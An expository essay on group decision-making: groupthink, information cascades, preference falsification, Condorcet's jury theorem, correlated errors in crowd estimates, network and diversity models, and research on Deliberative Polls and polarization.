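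There has been little research on groupthink, considering how famous the idea is. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, reports fewer than two dozen studies between 1972 and 1998. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and experiments, described the evidence as small but growing, and valued the theory mainly as a source of ideas for research. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

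Investigators still use the term "groupthink" to explain disasters. *Group Judgments* (Sunstein, 2004) recounts how a Senate committee accused the CIA of groupthink for assuming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The committee found that the agency had considered few alternatives, pressed people to withhold criticism, and failed to use its own procedures for challenging assumptions. These faults are serious whether or not they form a single syndrome. There is reasonable evidence that domineering leaders narrow a discussion and that people hide their doubts, but much less evidence that Janis's conditions and symptoms occur together as he supposed.

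### When the question is about values

Almost all of these experiments used questions with a right answer, or at least one that the full information clearly favored. Sunstein argues that if deliberation often fails on simple questions of fact, it will probably fail on disputed questions of value too, because the same pressures apply. This is a reasonable presumption, but the mechanisms do not all carry over to questions of value in the same way.

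Suppose the members of a hospital committee vote in turn on the age rule. A member's private evidence might be an intuition that the rule is unfair, or the experience of watching a healthy 75-year-old wait for a kidney. Copying the earlier voters makes sense only if one answer is right for everyone and those voters' intuitions are a fairly reliable guide to it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers. If the right answer depends partly on a person's own deepest commitments, other people's votes are weak evidence of how that person should vote.

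Even if there is one right answer, the doctors' arithmetic works only if they collected their evidence independently. If Dev and Elena's evidence had come from a single patient, it would have counted only once, and Farid would have been undecided instead of 57 percent in favor. Similarly, people who grew up in the same culture or trained in the same profession may share an intuition for the same reason. So there is often less reason to defer to a majority on values than there seems to be, and people who forget this will defer too much.

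A cascade about values may also be harder to break. An unfavorable drug study gives all the doctors the same new evidence, but nobody can publish a trial showing that an age rule is unjust. A patient's account of life on the waiting list might have an effect similar to the drug study's, though listeners can dismiss it as one person's point of view. But Bikhchandani and colleagues give examples of social attitudes that changed quickly. In the 1950s, Americans considered it scandalous for unmarried couples to live together, and by the 1980s they hardly noticed it. We can't tell from the speed of the change whether a cascade broke, whether people's values changed for other reasons, or whether many people had never minded and stopped pretending that they did.

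In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery and discussed who was guilty, with the critical clues divided among them. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, 67 percent found the culprit, compared with 35 percent of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and they could only make a judgment. The groups that expected a solution also paid more attention to the critical clues. People who discuss values rarely expect to prove anyone right, so they may stop looking for what others know as soon as they have an acceptable compromise.

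### Silence for the sake of reputation

Sunstein distinguishes people who keep quiet because they think others know better from those who fear disapproval. The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of the second motive in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Fear of disapproval matters especially for values, because an unpopular moral opinion can make someone seem like a bad person, whereas an unpopular opinion about a drug may make a doctor seem mistaken.

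The two kinds of silence can look the same in a meeting, but a secret ballot affects them differently. Farid thinks adopting the drug is the better bet, so he would vote for it in secret too. Someone would have to ask what he had seen to learn of his doubts. People who falsify their preferences would vote differently if nobody could identify them, as did the few participants at Pennsylvania State University who gave way aloud but kept their original opinion on the ballot. The motives can also mix. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the laboratory test and added a version that rewarded people for giving the same answer as others. Substantial cascades occurred there too. A person who follows the crowd in that setting may be learning from it, pleasing it, or both.

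Kuran uses thresholds to explain how a group can support something its members dislike. Suppose all ten members of a committee privately oppose a policy. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Eight will speak only once there are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 open opponents, respectively, and the last will never speak. With only one open opponent, nobody else objects, so the policy seems to have nine supporters. Now suppose one of the two members who were waiting for two opponents becomes willing to join just one. That makes two opponents, which is enough for the next member to object, and so on until there are nine. If the next member had needed three opponents instead of two, the opposition would have stopped at two. Private opinion is the same in both cases, and an outsider who saw only the nine apparent supporters could not have predicted either outcome.

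In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of the regimes' opponents. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected conformity enforced by punishment, unlike a cascade, to become sturdier as more people join. But in Kuran's account, a small change can end that conformity if people's thresholds lie close together. Otherwise, unwanted agreement can last for generations.

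Kuran also argues that long silence changes what people privately believe. If nobody defends an alternative in public, young people grow up without hearing the arguments for it and may never think of a view that their grandparents were afraid to express. He thinks this helped to preserve the Indian caste system, in which people who broke the rules risked being cast out. If he is right, a secret ballot can reveal private doubts only for a time, because pretended preferences eventually become sincere. The argument is plausible but difficult to test, since people who successfully hid their opinions left little record of them. After a revolution, many also have a motive to say that they had secretly opposed the old order.

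## When is a crowd's judgment better than its members'?

If three doctors are each right 70 percent of the time and each votes based on their own evidence, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With eleven doctors the figure rises to 92 percent, and with 101 it is above 99.99 percent. Combined independent judgments tend to beat most individual ones, an effect called the wisdom of crowds. Cascades and hidden doubts deprive a group of this benefit because they keep much of what its members know from affecting the result.

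### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem behind these figures in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options and rests on three assumptions. One option is correct, and would be correct however the group voted. Every voter has the same chance, p, of choosing it, and p is greater than 50 percent. The votes are independent, so knowing that one voter was right doesn't change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, as a group with an odd number of members grows, its chance of being right rises toward 100 percent.

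The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct side with probability p. The chance that exactly k of n voters are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. For eleven voters and p = 0.7, adding up the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct votes gives 0.92. The same calculation works against voters who are usually wrong. If each of the eleven has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority has a 25 percent chance.

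For questions of value, the most doubtful assumption may be that a correct answer exists, while for questions of fact it is usually that votes are independent. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that their votes will still be correlated if they heard the same witnesses, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room.

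Suppose the evidence that eleven jurors share is sound in five cases out of six and misleading in the sixth. Each juror is right 80 percent of the time when the evidence is sound and 20 percent of the time when it is misleading, which is still 70 percent overall. The majority is now right in about 83 percent of cases instead of 92. A jury of a million would do hardly any better, because it would almost always be right when the evidence was sound and almost always wrong when it was misleading. Adding jurors can correct individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not errors caused by the evidence itself.

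The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the claim that larger groups tend to do better, but rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. A larger group can even do worse if the new members are much less competent than the existing ones.

### The cost of correlated errors

Correlated errors are mistakes that people share because they draw on the same source or influence one another. Their cost is easiest to calculate when people estimate a number and someone takes the average. Suppose that, over many questions, each person's errors average out to zero and have variance v. The errors of any two people have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If r is 0, the average of n estimates has an error variance of v/n. Otherwise the variance is larger:

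(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The crowd is therefore only as reliable as a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People in the crowd | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent judges. Adding another 9,000 people like them would raise that effective number by less than 0.1, because it can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 would nearly double the original crowd's effective number, to 19.6. Someone who compared two members of the crowd would probably not notice a correlation as weak as 0.1.

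The formula treats every pair of people alike, but colleagues or neighbors are likely to share more errors than strangers do. So it matters whom we add to the crowd as well as how many.

### What the spread of guesses contributes

For any set of numerical guesses, there is an exact relationship between the crowd's error, its members' errors and how far the guesses are spread out:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

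The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses, so the crowd's squared error is never greater than its members' average. Scott Page popularized this identity as the diversity prediction theorem. It holds whether or not the guesses are independent.

Suppose three people guess 40, 60 and 80, and the true answer is 70. Their average is 60, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The guesses differ from their average by 20, 0 and 20, so their spread, the average of the squared differences, is 266.7. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 366.7 − 266.7 = 100. The table compares this crowd with three others facing the same question.

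| Guesses | Crowd error | Average individual error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80 | 100 | 366.7 | 266.7 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20, 60, 100 | 100 | 1,166.7 | 1,066.7 |
| 75, 75, 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

If everyone in the first crowd moves to 60, the crowd becomes more uniform but no more accurate. Greater spread alone doesn't improve accuracy either. The third crowd has four times the spread of the first but the same error, because its members' guesses are correspondingly worse. The fourth crowd is both uniform and more accurate.

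When everyone moves to 60, the average stays the same, but the range of guesses is lost. Someone consulting the original three would see that one of them thought the answer might be as high as 80. After they agree, nobody's guess is above the truth, and someone consulting them would see no reason in their answers to consider a higher number.

### When people see one another's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied this kind of convergence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), with 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and gave five estimates for each of six numerical questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned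 money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing.

A few people guessed far too high, so the ordinary average summarized the guesses poorly. The average first estimate was 838 murders, while the true number was 198. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which is calculated from the average of the estimates' logarithms and was 174.

Seeing others' answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the crowd's error. It also left the truth closer to the edge of the group's range. When the 12 estimates are listed in order, the truth ideally falls between the sixth and the seventh, but social influence shifted its position outward by about one place. Yet the students became more confident. An official who consulted such a group would find its members confident and close to agreement, though the group was no more accurate than before.

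However, the identity implies that if the spread falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error falls too, as it did when the guesses of 40, 60 and 80 all became 60. According to Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Seeing one another's answers made the students more accurate on average, but it did not help someone relying on the whole group for advice.

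Becker, Brackbill and Centola argued in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that influence can also help a crowd, depending on who sees whose estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. Some worked alone, and the rest were in networks of 40. In the decentralized networks, each person was linked to four others. In the centralized ones, one person was linked to everyone else, and the others were linked only to that person. People in the networks gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of those they were linked to, and revised their own twice.

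In the 13 decentralized networks, the error of the crowd's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the original guesses, and it fell in 12 of them. In the centralized networks, the error was as likely to rise as to fall.

According to the researchers, this happens because people with good first estimates tend to stick to them. In the earlier example, the guesses were 40, 60 and 80. If the person who guessed 40 is the least sure and moves to the average of the other two guesses, while the others don't move, the guesses become 70, 60 and 80. The crowd's average rises from 60 to 70, which is exactly right. But suppose the person who guessed 40 is at the center of a centralized network, and everyone moves halfway toward the average of the guesses they see. The 40 becomes 55, the 60 becomes 50 and the 80 becomes 60, so the crowd's average falls to 55, further from the truth. If the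 person who guessed 80 had been at the center, the average would have risen to 65.

Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the crowd's error. That may be so, but the two experiments' results were more similar than the papers' titles suggest. In both, people's estimates became much more alike, while the crowd became slightly more accurate at best. In the decentralized networks, the spread of estimates fell 43 percent, from 0.96 to 0.55, but the crowd's error fell only 11 percent.

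Researchers still disagree about which conditions matter most. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, considers centralization the most important network property, while *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* emphasizes where people's guesses lie before they communicate. These initial guesses matter for the median, the middle guess. On questions that involved counting or adding up, Becker and colleagues found that the average was on the same side of the median as the truth in 21 of 24 cases, so people who moved toward the average tended to bring the median closer to the truth. On questions where the average lies on the other side, the same movement would take the median further from the truth.

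### What discussion adds

The participants in these experiments exchanged numbers without explaining them. In a discussion, they could also share their evidence. Suppose eleven voters each have one independent piece of evidence that is 70 percent reliable. If they share it all, each can follow the majority of the evidence and be right 92 percent of the time, as often as the majority would be in a vote without discussion. But all eleven votes are then based on the same evidence, so their unanimity is no reason for extra confidence.

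Discussion helps more when the evidence is unevenly divided. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* identifies three ways a vote without discussion can misuse evidence, one of which is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three of five voters rely on a single report, the other two each have separate evidence, and each source is 70 percent reliable. The three always outvote the other two, so the group is right 70 percent of the time. If the voters pooled their evidence, they would be right 78 percent of the time.

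A vote also gives weak evidence as much weight as strong evidence. If one voter has evidence that is 90 percent reliable and two others each have evidence that is 60 percent reliable, their majority is right 79 percent of the time. If they compared what they knew, they would follow the strongest evidence and be right 90 percent of the time. Finally, some evidence is useful only in combination, as when one juror knows that the suspect was in town only on Tuesday and another knows that the crime happened on Wednesday.

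The paper's mathematical model suggests that discussion usually improves majority decisions, with four systematic exceptions in which it makes the overcounting worse. This could happen among five voters who each have separate evidence that is 70 percent reliable. If they all vote on their own evidence, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If two of them rely on a persuasive third member's evidence instead, those three votes decide the result and the group is right only 70 percent of the time. Experiments on hidden profiles give some reason to expect this, since groups mostly discuss what many of their members already know.

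*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested brief discussions on 5,180 people at a live event. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone. Among the 280 groups with complete data (1,400 people), the average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates.

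Answering twice can't explain this improvement, because averaging people's second answers on questions the groups had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3 percent. The groups were also more accurate than any of seven simple rules the researchers tried for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident members. In a smaller laboratory experiment, participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the most important part of reaching agreement. People may not know exactly how they settled on an answer, but these ratings fit the other results.

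Discussion reduced the spread of answers within each group and increased the spread between groups, as in the example of groups A and B rating a patient's usefulness to society. Two people from the same group now had similar errors, so including the second person's answer did little to improve the average. When the researchers averaged the answers of people from different groups, the error was 26 percent lower than when they used the same number of people from complete groups. The average answer of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first estimates.

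This result is often encouraging for discussion, but less so for a single committee. One group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of its five members' first estimates. The large gain came from combining the results of several separate discussions. The groups might have lost much of that gain if they had all talked to one another first.

Navajas and others, led by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand, then studied what makes such discussions effective. Their follow-up, *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in Nature Communications. Its three experiments had 900 participants in total, according to ScienceAlert. Groups of four discussed estimation questions in online chatrooms, so the researchers had a full record of each discussion.

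In the first experiment, groups that broke a question into parts were more accurate than groups that mainly compared their initial numbers. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group might agree on how many stories a building that tall would have and the height of each story, then multiply. The second experiment tested whether this method caused the improvement. Half of the 60 groups watched a video telling them to use it, and the other half watched one telling them to share their estimates. Stafford reports in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that the groups that used the method did better, with a standardized effect of 0.26. He trusts the research but notes that 30 groups per condition is not many.

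In the third experiment, everyone used the method, alone or in a group. The method helped people working alone, but the groups were still more accurate, even when the researchers averaged the individuals' answers. Perhaps group members catch mistakes in one another's assumptions before those mistakes affect the final number. The experiments covered only numerical estimates, where people can break a question down without disagreeing about what they are trying to find out.

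### Sparse and dense networks

Everyone in the candy-jar experiments saw the same picture regardless of their beliefs, but in science, people's beliefs also affect what evidence they collect next. Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. The simulated scientists choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new treatment that might be better or worse. Those who think the new one is probably better try it on some patients, and they and their contacts update their beliefs based on the results. The others use the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one. If the new treatment is better but everyone gives up on it, no further evidence arrives and the mistake is permanent.

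Suppose the old treatment works half the time and the new one 55 percent of the time. A scientist who tries the new one on ten patients will see four successes or fewer 26 percent of the time. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky early trials can lead them all to stop testing the new treatment. If the scientists form a ring and each hears only from two neighbors, the bad results take longer to spread, so scientists elsewhere keep testing it, and their results may eventually change the others' minds. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities settled more slowly than densely connected ones but found the better treatment more often.

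Zollman (2010) applied the idea to stomach ulcers in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the theory was largely right. It might have survived if fewer people had heard of the 1954 study, or if some had believed in it strongly enough to continue anyway. In Zollman's model, either less communication or stronger initial beliefs can help. But when communication is sparse and initial beliefs are very strong, the scientists can go on disagreeing instead of settling on the better treatment. The community benefits when disagreement lasts long enough for scientists to test the alternatives and then ends.

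Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) objected in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that sparse networks have this advantage only for parameters that make the problem hard, such as few scientists, little data collected by each, or nearly equal treatments. On easier problems, scientists in almost any network find the truth, and those in dense networks find it sooner. This seriously limits advice to keep scientists apart, especially since nobody knows beforehand exactly how hard a problem is.

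There is some experimental evidence for the underlying trade-off. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes a laboratory experiment in which dense networks at first helped groups solve a complex problem, but good solutions then spread so quickly that people explored fewer alternatives.

### Diversity and ability

Exploration also depends on whether people search in different ways. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Lu Hong and Scott Page, 2004) makes a famous claim often shortened to "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points with random values. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever this led to a higher value. When a solver could no longer improve, another member of the team took over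 from there. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers typically finished higher than teams of the ten who did best alone.

The best solvers tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places. Similarly, if the two best inspectors of a design with ten faults find the same seven, they find only seven together. A weaker inspector who finds five, including the three they missed, would be a better partner for either of them.

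Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that wherever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can make progress. It also lets the population grow so large that it contains many copies of every solver. The "best" team then consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck, while a large enough random team includes someone who can make progress wherever another member is stuck. Thompson argued that this conclusion follows almost trivially from the assumptions and has no bearing on real teams. She also attributed the result of the simulation to randomness rather than diversity, because randomness can help a search escape from a dead end.

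Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, since no employer chooses between ten identical experts and a team that is sure to have an answer to every difficulty. Her explanation of the simulation is more doubtful. Daniel Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that choosing a team at random helps because the team tends to be diverse.

The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. Because the values on the circle are random, a solver who does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, so "ability" is hardly expertise. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values and a good method can work on more than one problem. On these landscapes, teams of the best solvers could outperform random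 teams.

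## Does structured deliberation prevent polarization and uniformity?

In most of the experiments on group polarization, people had only one another's arguments to draw on. When a committee votes around the table, its members can also copy whoever speaks first. Organizers can address both problems. The best-known attempt is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a better chance to consider it.

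### How a Deliberative Poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. A research organization recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from across the United States. Before seeing any materials, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. They then received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked the briefing for balance and accuracy.

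In September 2019 the participants spent a long weekend in Dallas. The organizers assigned them at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator who tried to cover the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal view. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another, and the panels answered between discussions. The groups took no votes and did not have to reach a verdict. At the end, the participants answered the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 other voters answered both surveys but received no briefing and had no organized discussion.

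Each step addresses a problem with ordinary discussion. Random assignment makes it less likely that everyone in a group leans the same way, and the briefing can supply arguments no member would have thought of. Without a show of hands, participants have fewer choices to copy and less reason to worry about being in the minority. Other formats lack some of these protections. A citizens' jury, for example, asks up to two dozen people to try to agree on a recommendation, which pushes them toward uniformity whatever they think of the arguments.

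### Twenty-one polls

Luskin and colleagues pooled the results of 21 Deliberative Polls, 16 face to face and five online. Most took place in the United States or Britain, and the others were in the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues. The researchers calculated H and P, their measures of homogenization and polarization, for each of the 2,601 group-issue pairs.

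The spread of views within the group fell in 59.5 percent of the pairs, but the average fall was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a group of 20 with an average of 0.6 and a middling spread, two members could produce a larger fall if one moved from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other from 1 to 0.9. Group polarization occurred in 45.4 percent of the pairs. On average P was −0.022, which means that groups moved a little toward the midpoint. Groups moved toward the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members slightly less than half the time.

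The participants' answers did change, so these averages are not close to zero simply because people ignored the discussion. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.203, about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale. The average opinion of a whole poll moved less, by 0.092, because some people's movements up the scale canceled out other people's movements down.

Social pressure should have made the groups more uniform and more extreme. Participants changed their answers a good deal, but the groups showed little of either effect, so Luskin and colleagues conclude that people probably weighed the merits to a considerable extent.

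The figures are good evidence that social pressure did not dominate these discussions. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because careless survey answers also change without any consistent pattern. Goyal and colleagues analyzed two large online polls, on bullying in virtual worlds (2022) and rules for generative AI (2023), whose control groups give a sense of how much this matters. The study's rank correlation, τ, translates into the share of pairs of people who swapped places. On the typical question in 2022, about 38 percent of pairs swapped among those who deliberated and 35 percent among those who only answered twice. In 2023 the figures were 34 and 31 percent.

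Deliberation increased the reordering on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, but most of the reordering would have happened without it. Some of the gross change of 0.203 that Luskin and colleagues report would presumably have happened without deliberation too.

The control groups also suggest that the slight homogenization in the 21 polls may not have much to do with deliberation. On nearly every question, people who answered twice without deliberating were closer together the second time. In 2022 their variance typically fell by 6.8 percent. The same drop would lower a standard deviation of 0.245 by about 0.008, which is more than half of the 0.013 decrease that Luskin and colleagues found. Among people who deliberated, the spread grew on 39 percent of the questions in 2022 but only 9 percent in 2023, so polls with the same format can differ considerably.

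### What changed people's minds?

Transcripts can show more directly whether people responded to reasons. *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) studied an online Deliberative Poll from early 2004, in which 264 Americans discussed issues such as the Iraq war and free trade. Coders rated how well speakers justified each statement and noted whether the statement was addressed to a particular person.

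Justified arguments addressed to a particular person predicted how that person's opinion would change. On all four issues Westwood analyzed this way, each such argument from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative participants were associated with smaller conservative shifts on three of the four issues. People who learned more facts were no more likely to change their opinions.

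This fits the idea that people respond to reasons. But Westwood counted only justified arguments and did not compare them with unjustified remarks directed at the same person, so some of the effect may come from being singled out. A person who hears five good arguments from liberals and one from a conservative may also be reasoning well from a lopsided sample, as Ana, Ben and Carla did when they discussed the hospital's age rule.

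Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2021 event where 617 participants discussed mostly political and economic reforms. They used a language model to rate whether each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal under discussion, then compared the ratings with changes in opinion. When the average statement was one point more favorable on a three-point scale, the group's opinion typically moved 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Even participants who had said nothing about the proposal moved 1.2 points further.

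The association was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, which is how the researchers measured justification. Introducing new ideas made no detectable difference. This is surprising under the persuasive-arguments explanation of polarization, in which people change their minds because they hear arguments that are new to them, but the measure of novelty may have been poor. The study also had no control group, and participants may have spoken in favor of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them. Still, members seem to follow the balance of opinion they hear, especially when speakers illustrate their points. Random assignment keeps that balance from always favoring the side a group started on, but it doesn't make people weigh both sides equally.

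### Eighty studies with conflicting results

Findings are much less consistent outside Deliberative Polls. *Deliberation and Polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022. Some covered classroom discussions of less than an hour, and others citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Deliberation increased polarization in 29 studies and reduced it in 31. Definitions of polarization varied across the studies and included movement toward one extreme, a growing gap between camps, and dislike of the other side.

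The results varied sharply with the design of the discussion and the journal's discipline. The remaining studies in each row of the table were inconclusive.

| | Number of studies | Found an increase (%) | Found a decrease (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members chosen to be similar | 11 | 64 | 27 |
| Members chosen to differ | 42 | 26 | 55 |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24 | 52 |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56 | 16 |
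| Political science | 39 | 35 | 59 |
| Social psychology | 19 | 58 | 16 |

Political scientists usually mix the members and hire a facilitator, while psychologists more often study short discussions among small groups without a facilitator. We can't tell from the table which of these differences matters, so it doesn't show that mixed membership and a facilitator are enough to prevent polarization and uniformity. The table also gives a classroom experiment as much weight as a national poll.

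Publication bias could also explain part of the contrast between disciplines. Caluwaerts and colleagues point out that many political scientists expect deliberation to overcome disagreement, whereas psychologists who study group polarization expect groups to become more extreme. In each field, studies that confirm the expectation may be easier to publish. A facilitator might also convey the organizers' hopes to the participants, who then give moderate answers to please them.

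The review contains some small inconsistencies, none of which changes the overall pattern. For social psychology, its text gives 61 percent for increases and 17 percent for decreases, while its table gives 57.9 and 15.8 percent. The text also gives seven of 80 studies as 23.7 percent, though the table correctly has 8.8. A more serious limitation is that nearly nine in ten of the studies reported effects measured immediately after the discussion, and very few examined whether those effects lasted.

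### Like-minded groups with rules

A Finnish experiment varied the makeup of discussion groups while keeping the rules of discussion the same. In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) measured attitudes to immigration on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded or mixed groups. All 207 participants received a short factual briefing. A moderator led each discussion under written rules that required members to respect other opinions, justify their own and stay open to other points of view.

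In the mixed groups, participants who wanted to restrict immigration moved from an average of 4.33 to 6.12, while the permissive participants hardly changed. In the like-minded groups, restrictive participants moved 0.67 points in the permissive direction, although they should have become more restrictive according to Sunstein's law. Only the permissive like-minded groups polarized, and only slightly.

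People selected for low scores tend to score somewhat higher the next time, which may account for some of the movement among the restrictive participants. But this would affect both kinds of group equally, so it can't explain why the shift was 1.1 points larger in the mixed groups. That difference was evidently due to hearing the other side. The result for like-minded groups is less secure because only five of them were restrictive. More than half of the restrictive people the researchers invited did not come, and they had stronger views than those who did.

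Every like-minded group in this experiment had a moderator and rules, so it doesn't show that the rules prevented polarization. A later Finnish experiment compared like-minded groups with and without rules and a facilitator, using 187 people who discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups without them tended to polarize, but having both could prevent this. This is fairly direct evidence that the way a discussion is run affects polarization, even when everyone starts on the same side.

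The moderate groups did not necessarily reach better opinions. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, returned to the immigration experiment and disputed the usual assumption that moderation is desirable and polarization suspicious. They have a point, because being at the midpoint of a scale does not make a view more likely to be the one a well-informed person would hold. All three statistically significant changes in the experiment were in the permissive direction. The facts may have favored that side, or permissive answers may have seemed more respectable after a day of polite discussion with researchers present.

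### When everyone moves the same way

A group can keep its internal disagreement and still shift as a whole because its members have all read the same briefing and heard the same experts. If every group in a poll shifts this way, the usual measures may not detect it.

Suppose one group starts with an average of 0.45 and another with 0.55, and a persuasive briefing moves everyone up by 0.09. The spread within each group stays the same, so H is zero. The first group crosses the midpoint to 0.54, so its P is −0.09. The second moves further from the midpoint, to 0.64, so its P is 0.09. The average P across the two groups is also zero, even though every participant moved the same distance in the same direction.

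The 21 polls show some common movement of this kind. The net change of 0.092 is seven times the average fall in spread and four times the average movement toward the midpoint. It is also 45 percent of the gross change, so if everyone had moved the same distance, about 73 percent of people would have moved one way and 27 percent the other.

In America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that deeply divided Republicans and Democrats. On each, at least 15 percent of one party had given the lowest possible rating, at least 15 percent of the other had given the highest, and most members with an opinion agreed with their own party's extreme. After the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer together on 22 of the 26. The result was statistically significant on 20 proposals compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed. Those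 20 include one proposal, on rejoining a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favor.

The participants also felt more warmly toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Some of the weekend's effects faded, but participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's more than a year later.

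The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less. Where they did converge, they seldom did so by moving toward each other. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, but opposition among Democrats also grew, from 58 to 75 percent. The gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction. The parties' averages moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 divisive proposals, though some of these movements were tiny. None of the 26 showed statistically significant moves by both parties toward each other from opposite sides.

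This can happen for a good reason. If most people did not know an important fact about refugees, learning it should move Republicans and Democrats alike. But a shared mistake in the briefing, or an argument that the experts on both sides had overlooked, could produce the same pattern. America in One Room had about 40 small groups. If the shared materials and experts caused the errors in their conclusions to have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 groups would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. Someone who saw 40 discussions reach similar conclusions could easily become too confident in them.

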